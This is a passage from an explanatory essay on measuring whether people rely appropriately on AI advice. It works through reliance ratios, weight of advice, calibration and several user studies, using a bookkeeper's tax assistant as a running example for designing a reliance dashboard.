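relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ times the person was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose the bookkeeper starts out wrong on 20 questions that the assistant gets right, and switches to its answer on 12 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 60%. If she starts out right on 10 questions that it gets wrong, and keeps her answer on 7, her relative self-reliance is 70%. Both ratios leave out questions on which she and the assistant agreed from the start, because it is hard to tell from those whether she relies on it. Raees and Papangelis found that nearly half of the 22 experiments they reviewed used these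 ratios.

The two ratios have to be read together, because a person who always switches scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Someone who switches at random 70% of the time scores about 70% and 30%. Random switching at any rate gives a total of about 100%, so a higher total is a sign that the person can tell the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. The bookkeeper's total is 130%, which means she switches more often when the assistant is right than when it is wrong.

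A single score for appropriate reliance hides this distinction. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the AI is right 75% of the time. A person who follows it on a randomly chosen share f of questions will have an appropriate reliance of

0.75 × f + 0.25 × (1 − f)

If she follows the AI's advice 70% of the time, she scores 60%. Following it 90% of the time raises her score to 70%, though she is no better at spotting its mistakes.

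Something similar happened in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. One group of 60 people saw only the AI's overall verdict on each price. Another 60 also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each verdict.

| | Overall verdict only | All verdicts, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
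| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Appropriate reliance | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Expected score from following it equally often, but at random | 57.5% | 62.1% |

The last row applies the formula to each group's overall rate of following the AI. The resulting score rises by 4.6 points, while the actual score rose by 5.1, so nearly all of the improvement came from following the AI more. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement in people's ability to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones.

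Participants followed the AI more when they could see that its verdicts on the photographs and the specifications agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Outside the experiment, agreement between two sources often makes an answer more likely to be right, so participants were probably applying a sensible rule where it didn't work.

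When an AI is very accurate, general acceptance matters more and discrimination matters less. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a person who accepts everything scores 95%, and perfect discrimination would add at most five points. Discrimination also becomes harder to measure, because there are few questions that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong. If the person is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, there would be only about four such questions in 100.

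### Feedback on the AI's accuracy

Outcome feedback could improve reliance by teaching people how much to trust the AI in general, or when to trust it. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, compared outcome feedback with explanations of how an AI makes its predictions. They ran the experiment twice, with 800 people and then with 711.

Participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple. After each revised estimate, half the groups learned what the couple had decided.

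The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI with a quantity called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − AI's estimate)

If a participant starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and moves to 50%, the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its estimate.

Outcome feedback raised the weight people gave the AI's advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The explanations had smaller, unreliable effects. But feedback improved the accuracy of people's final estimates much less than it increased their trust in the AI, and the improvement was statistically significant only in the first experiment.

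Ahn and colleagues also counted how many estimates got better or worse after people saw the AI's. These are the results for the groups without explanations:

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overall fall in error after seeing the AI's estimate | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| Share of estimates that got better | 57% | 57% |
| Average fall in error for those estimates | 30.7% | 43.3% |
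| Share of estimates that got worse | 21% | 23% |
| Average rise in error for those estimates | 62.3% | 71.7% |

People with feedback gained more when the AI helped them and lost more when it misled them, but the AI didn't help them more often than it helped people without feedback. We would expect this if feedback taught them to follow the AI more closely on every couple, rather than to tell when it was right. Following it more closely was still a good policy, because the AI was more accurate than they were on average.

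Feedback also made people react to individual failures. When following the AI had made an estimate worse, participants gave its advice less weight when judging the next couple, and their next estimate tended to be less accurate. Whether a couple wants a second date is partly luck, so even a good estimate will often look wrong afterwards. The bookkeeper has a similar problem when an answer depends on how a particular official sees the case.

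The experiment used a conventional prediction model and only ten couples that counted. More recent experiments suggest that what people learn from feedback depends on the clues available. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones because its confidence score was a reliable clue and they had 50 trials to learn to use it. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made students more likely to accept a wrong answer from an adviser that had always been right before.

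So the bookkeeper might learn from feedback that her assistant is right on 55% of tax questions, and start checking all its tax answers. To check only the wrong answers, she would also need a sign that distinguishes them from the right ones, such as a missing reference to official guidance.

### Why it helps to know one's own accuracy

Suppose an AI is right on 75% of both easy and hard questions, and its user knows this. Half the questions are easy and half are hard, and she is right on 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. If she also knows her own accuracy, she will answer the easy questions herself and use the AI for the hard ones, which gives her 82.5% overall. If she is overconfident and thinks she is right on 80% of the hard ones, she will ignore the AI and score 75%. If she is underconfident and thinks she is right on only 70% of the easy ones, she will use the AI for everything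 and also score 75%. In both cases she loses the whole benefit of combining her skill with the AI's.

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested whether people who know their own ability gain more from AI. They showed 732 people 160 photographs each and asked them to estimate the chance that the person in each was over 21. They randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half the photographs, and the rest never saw one.

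The researchers defined a person's calibration as

−|average confidence − accuracy|

where a score of 0 is perfect. Someone who says there is a 20% chance that a person is over 21 is 80% confident that the person is younger. If her average confidence is 80% but she is right 65% of the time, her score is −15 points. Working alone, about four in five participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

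The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from about 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more. The estimated gain was nearly 10 points for people with low ability who knew it, but only about three for people with high ability and poor calibration. Less confident people did relatively badly on photographs that the AI got wrong, and more confident people did relatively badly on those it got right, as expected from the example above.

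Still, 68% of the people who had the AI's help did worse than they would have by copying it. They knew the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best, so most of them should have deferred to it more.

Caplin and colleagues also simulated what would happen if everyone were perfectly calibrated. The accuracy gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.8 points without AI and 3.9 points with it. In the simulation, the gap with AI fell to 2.3 points because the least able people were also among the worst calibrated.

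That result doesn't show that better calibration causes people to gain more from AI, because the researchers measured calibration but didn't change it. Well-calibrated people may also be more careful or better at handling probabilities, and those traits could explain the gains. General intelligence is an unlikely explanation, because the link hardly changed after the researchers adjusted for scores on a reasoning test. Participants received no feedback on the photographs, so the study can't show whether feedback would have made them better calibrated or helped them use the AI.

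### A lesson that seemed to help some and harm others

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested such feedback on 249 people. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions about the logic of short arguments. After answering each question, they saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on four of the six. Participants then estimated how many of their final answers were right.

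Next, a random half of the participants took a four-question tutorial that showed the correct answers and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. The other half answered the same questions without this feedback. Everyone then answered six more questions with the AI's help.

The researchers looked separately at people who had underrated and overrated themselves on the first six questions. The table shows results for the 37 underraters and 50 overraters who took the tutorial.

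| | Underraters, before | Underraters, after | Overraters, before | Overraters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Relative AI reliance | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
| Relative self-reliance | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |

All the falls among underraters were significant, but the gains among overraters didn't pass the strict threshold He and colleagues set because they were testing several hypotheses. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial corrected the overraters' inflated view of themselves but left some underraters thinking they were better than the AI.

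The ratios don't fit that account of the underraters very well. If the underraters had become too sure of themselves, they should have kept more of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but they kept far fewer. The ratio is rough, though, because the AI was wrong on only two questions in each set of six.

Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by scores closer to the average. Suppose everyone has a 60% chance of getting each question right and guesses that they got four out of six, and the tutorial has no effect. People who happen to get five or six right will count as underraters, and those who get three or fewer as overraters.

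| | First six questions | Next six questions |
|---|---|---|
| Underraters' accuracy | 87% | 60% |
| Overraters' accuracy | 42% | 60% |
| Average error in both groups' estimates of their own score | 1.4 questions | 1.0 question |

People who underrated themselves appear to get worse, and those who overrated themselves appear to improve. Both groups seem to become better judges of themselves, though nobody has learned anything. In the experiment, the average error in these self-estimates fell by about the same proportion, from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

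The researchers assigned the tutorial at random, so comparing everyone who took it with everyone who didn't avoids this problem. On the last six questions, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or reliance. He and colleagues think the benefit to some people cancelled out the harm to others, but a tutorial with no effect would produce the same result. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing underraters who took the tutorial with underraters who didn't, and doing the same for overraters.

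The tutorial may also have given people a misleading impression of the AI, which was right on only two of the tutorial's four questions but on two-thirds of the other questions. A dashboard that highlights the assistant's most instructive mistakes could have the same flaw. If the bookkeeper sees five memorable errors without the 95 answers that were fine, she may trust the assistant too little.

### Better calibrated, but feeling worse

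People's confidence in their own answers, like their beliefs about an AI, can be right on average but too high for some answers and too low for others. Suppose a person gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets seven right, then gives ten with 60% confidence and gets eight right. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 75%, but she was 20 points overconfident on the first ten and 20 points underconfident on the second ten.

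*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure that detects this, expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. The person in the example has an error of 20 points.

In one of their studies, 241 people predicted strangers' incomes from short profiles, without any AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

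- One group had to think of reasons why the opposite of their prediction might be true.
- Another bet up to ten coins on each prediction.
- A third first made 20 extra predictions, with feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy.
- A control group just made predictions and stated their confidence.

Considering the opposite and receiving feedback both reduced calibration error, while betting had no significant effect. But the control group, which had the largest calibration error, was more likely to say its confidence was appropriate than the two groups that improved. People who have just seen their mistakes, or had to argue against themselves, may have good reason to be less sure that they can judge their own accuracy.

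Ma and colleagues then tested whether the feedback improved reliance on AI. Another 117 people predicted incomes with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. Among those who had first received feedback, confidence matched accuracy more closely, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. They rejected fewer of the AI's right answers but accepted about as many of its wrong ones.

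However, the fall in under-reliance may be mostly due to practice. The feedback group had made 20 extra predictions, and their first answers were already right 78% of the time, slightly more often than the AI's. People who get more answers right on their own will also agree more often with an AI that is right, even if they ignore it. When the researchers looked only at cases where people's first answers differed from the AI's, the feedback group's final answers were not significantly more accurate.

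Going with the more confident side also led to some mistakes. The feedback group made fewer errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, but more when it wasn't. The bookkeeper could have this problem if she learned to be less confident in her own tax knowledge while her assistant sounded equally certain about everything.

### Feedback on one's own pattern of reliance

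A dashboard could also show people how often they follow or override the AI. Raees and Papangelis list the interventions that experiments on appropriate reliance have commonly tested, such as second opinions, explanations and making people think before they see the AI's answer. Their list doesn't include showing people their own record of following and overriding the AI. Seven studies of the tested interventions found a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five found a negative one and six found no clear effect.

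There are reasons to doubt that a simple count of overrides would help. Suppose the bookkeeper answers 100 yes-or-no tax questions before seeing the assistant's answers. She is right on 85% and the assistant on 55%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 46 questions. She will be right on about 38 of those and the assistant on about eight.

Now suppose her dashboard shows that she overrode the assistant on 30 of the 46. She could have ended up with 38 right answers or only 22, and the dashboard would look the same. She would have 38 if she kept 30 right answers and switched to the assistant's answer on all eight questions where it was right, and 22 if she kept 22 right answers and eight wrong ones.

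A dashboard that also recorded the correct answers could calculate her two ratios. But her relative AI reliance would depend on eight questions, so a single decision would change it by more than 12 percentage points. She would also have to answer every question herself before seeing the assistant's answer. At 50 minutes per question, that would take more than 80 hours, and she uses the assistant partly to avoid that work.

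To decide on a general policy, she could learn more from the 46 disagreements themselves. She was right in 38 of them, so she should usually keep her own answer once she has worked it out. To show this, the dashboard has to record who was right, but not which answer she finally chose.

### What people say and what they do

People may not notice how much an AI has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people considered buying four products for a friend. They rated each product after reading its description. They then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in random order, and rated the product again after each.

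The researchers measured how far each source moved people's ratings toward the opinion it expressed. After each product, participants also ranked the description, summary and reviews by helpfulness. On average, they ranked the reviews clearly first and the summary about level with the description.

| Did the ranking match the source that moved people more? | Ratings of the product | Intention to buy |
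|---|---|---|
| Yes | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| No, they ranked the reviews higher but the AI summary moved them more | 28.3% | 27.8% |
| No, they ranked the AI summary higher but the reviews moved them more | 5.5% | 4.8% |

People's rankings therefore partly reflected what had influenced them, but the correlation between rank and influence was weak, at about 0.22 to 0.25. When people got the rankings wrong, they nearly always gave the AI too little credit.

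Some of these mismatches may not be mistakes. The summary had much more influence when people saw it before the reviews. Someone who reads a favourable summary may raise her rating straight away, then read favourable reviews that leave it unchanged. She could reasonably find the reviews more helpful because they gave her grounds to believe the summary. Wang and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and treat it as exploratory.

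They suggest showing people afterwards which source they said they preferred and which one actually influenced them, but haven't tested this. It would give people feedback on their own pattern of reliance without anyone needing to know the right answer. It could make them more aware of the AI's influence, but it couldn't show whether that influence was good for them, since they would have no reason to resist an accurate summary.

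People's trust ratings can also differ from how much they rely on AI. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who were generally inclined to trust automation reported slightly more trust in the AI, but that inclination did not correlate significantly with any measure of reliance. Average trust barely changed, from 3.00 out of 5 before the tutorial to 3.02 after it.

Survey answers might therefore be a misleading way to evaluate a dashboard. If Ma and colleagues had only asked people whether their confidence was appropriate, the control condition would have looked better than the two methods that worked. A team that designs a dashboard by asking users how well they understand their own abilities could likewise reject a version that corrects users' mistakes in favor of one that leaves them comfortable.

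Surveys can also make a dashboard look better than it is. Suppose the bookkeeper sees her own report and says in a survey that she will be more careful about tax. She might then check the assistant's wrong answers more often, check everything more often, or change nothing, and her survey answer would be the same in each case.

Surveys can still show whether people understand a dashboard, find it unpleasant or want to keep it. They can also help explain logged changes in behaviour. For example, if the bookkeeper stops asking about tax after seeing her report, a survey could show whether she had lost trust in the assistant or felt embarrassed by how many questions she had asked.

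Logs of what people check come closer to measuring reliance, but they also need careful interpretation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), people judged factual claims with an AI's help and could easily look at the underlying evidence. They consulted the evidence less when the AI explained its verdict in ordinary language, but still turned to it when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. If a dashboard counted only how often people opened the evidence, its readers could mistake all of the reduction for carelessness, although some people may have skipped the evidence because the explanation was good enough.
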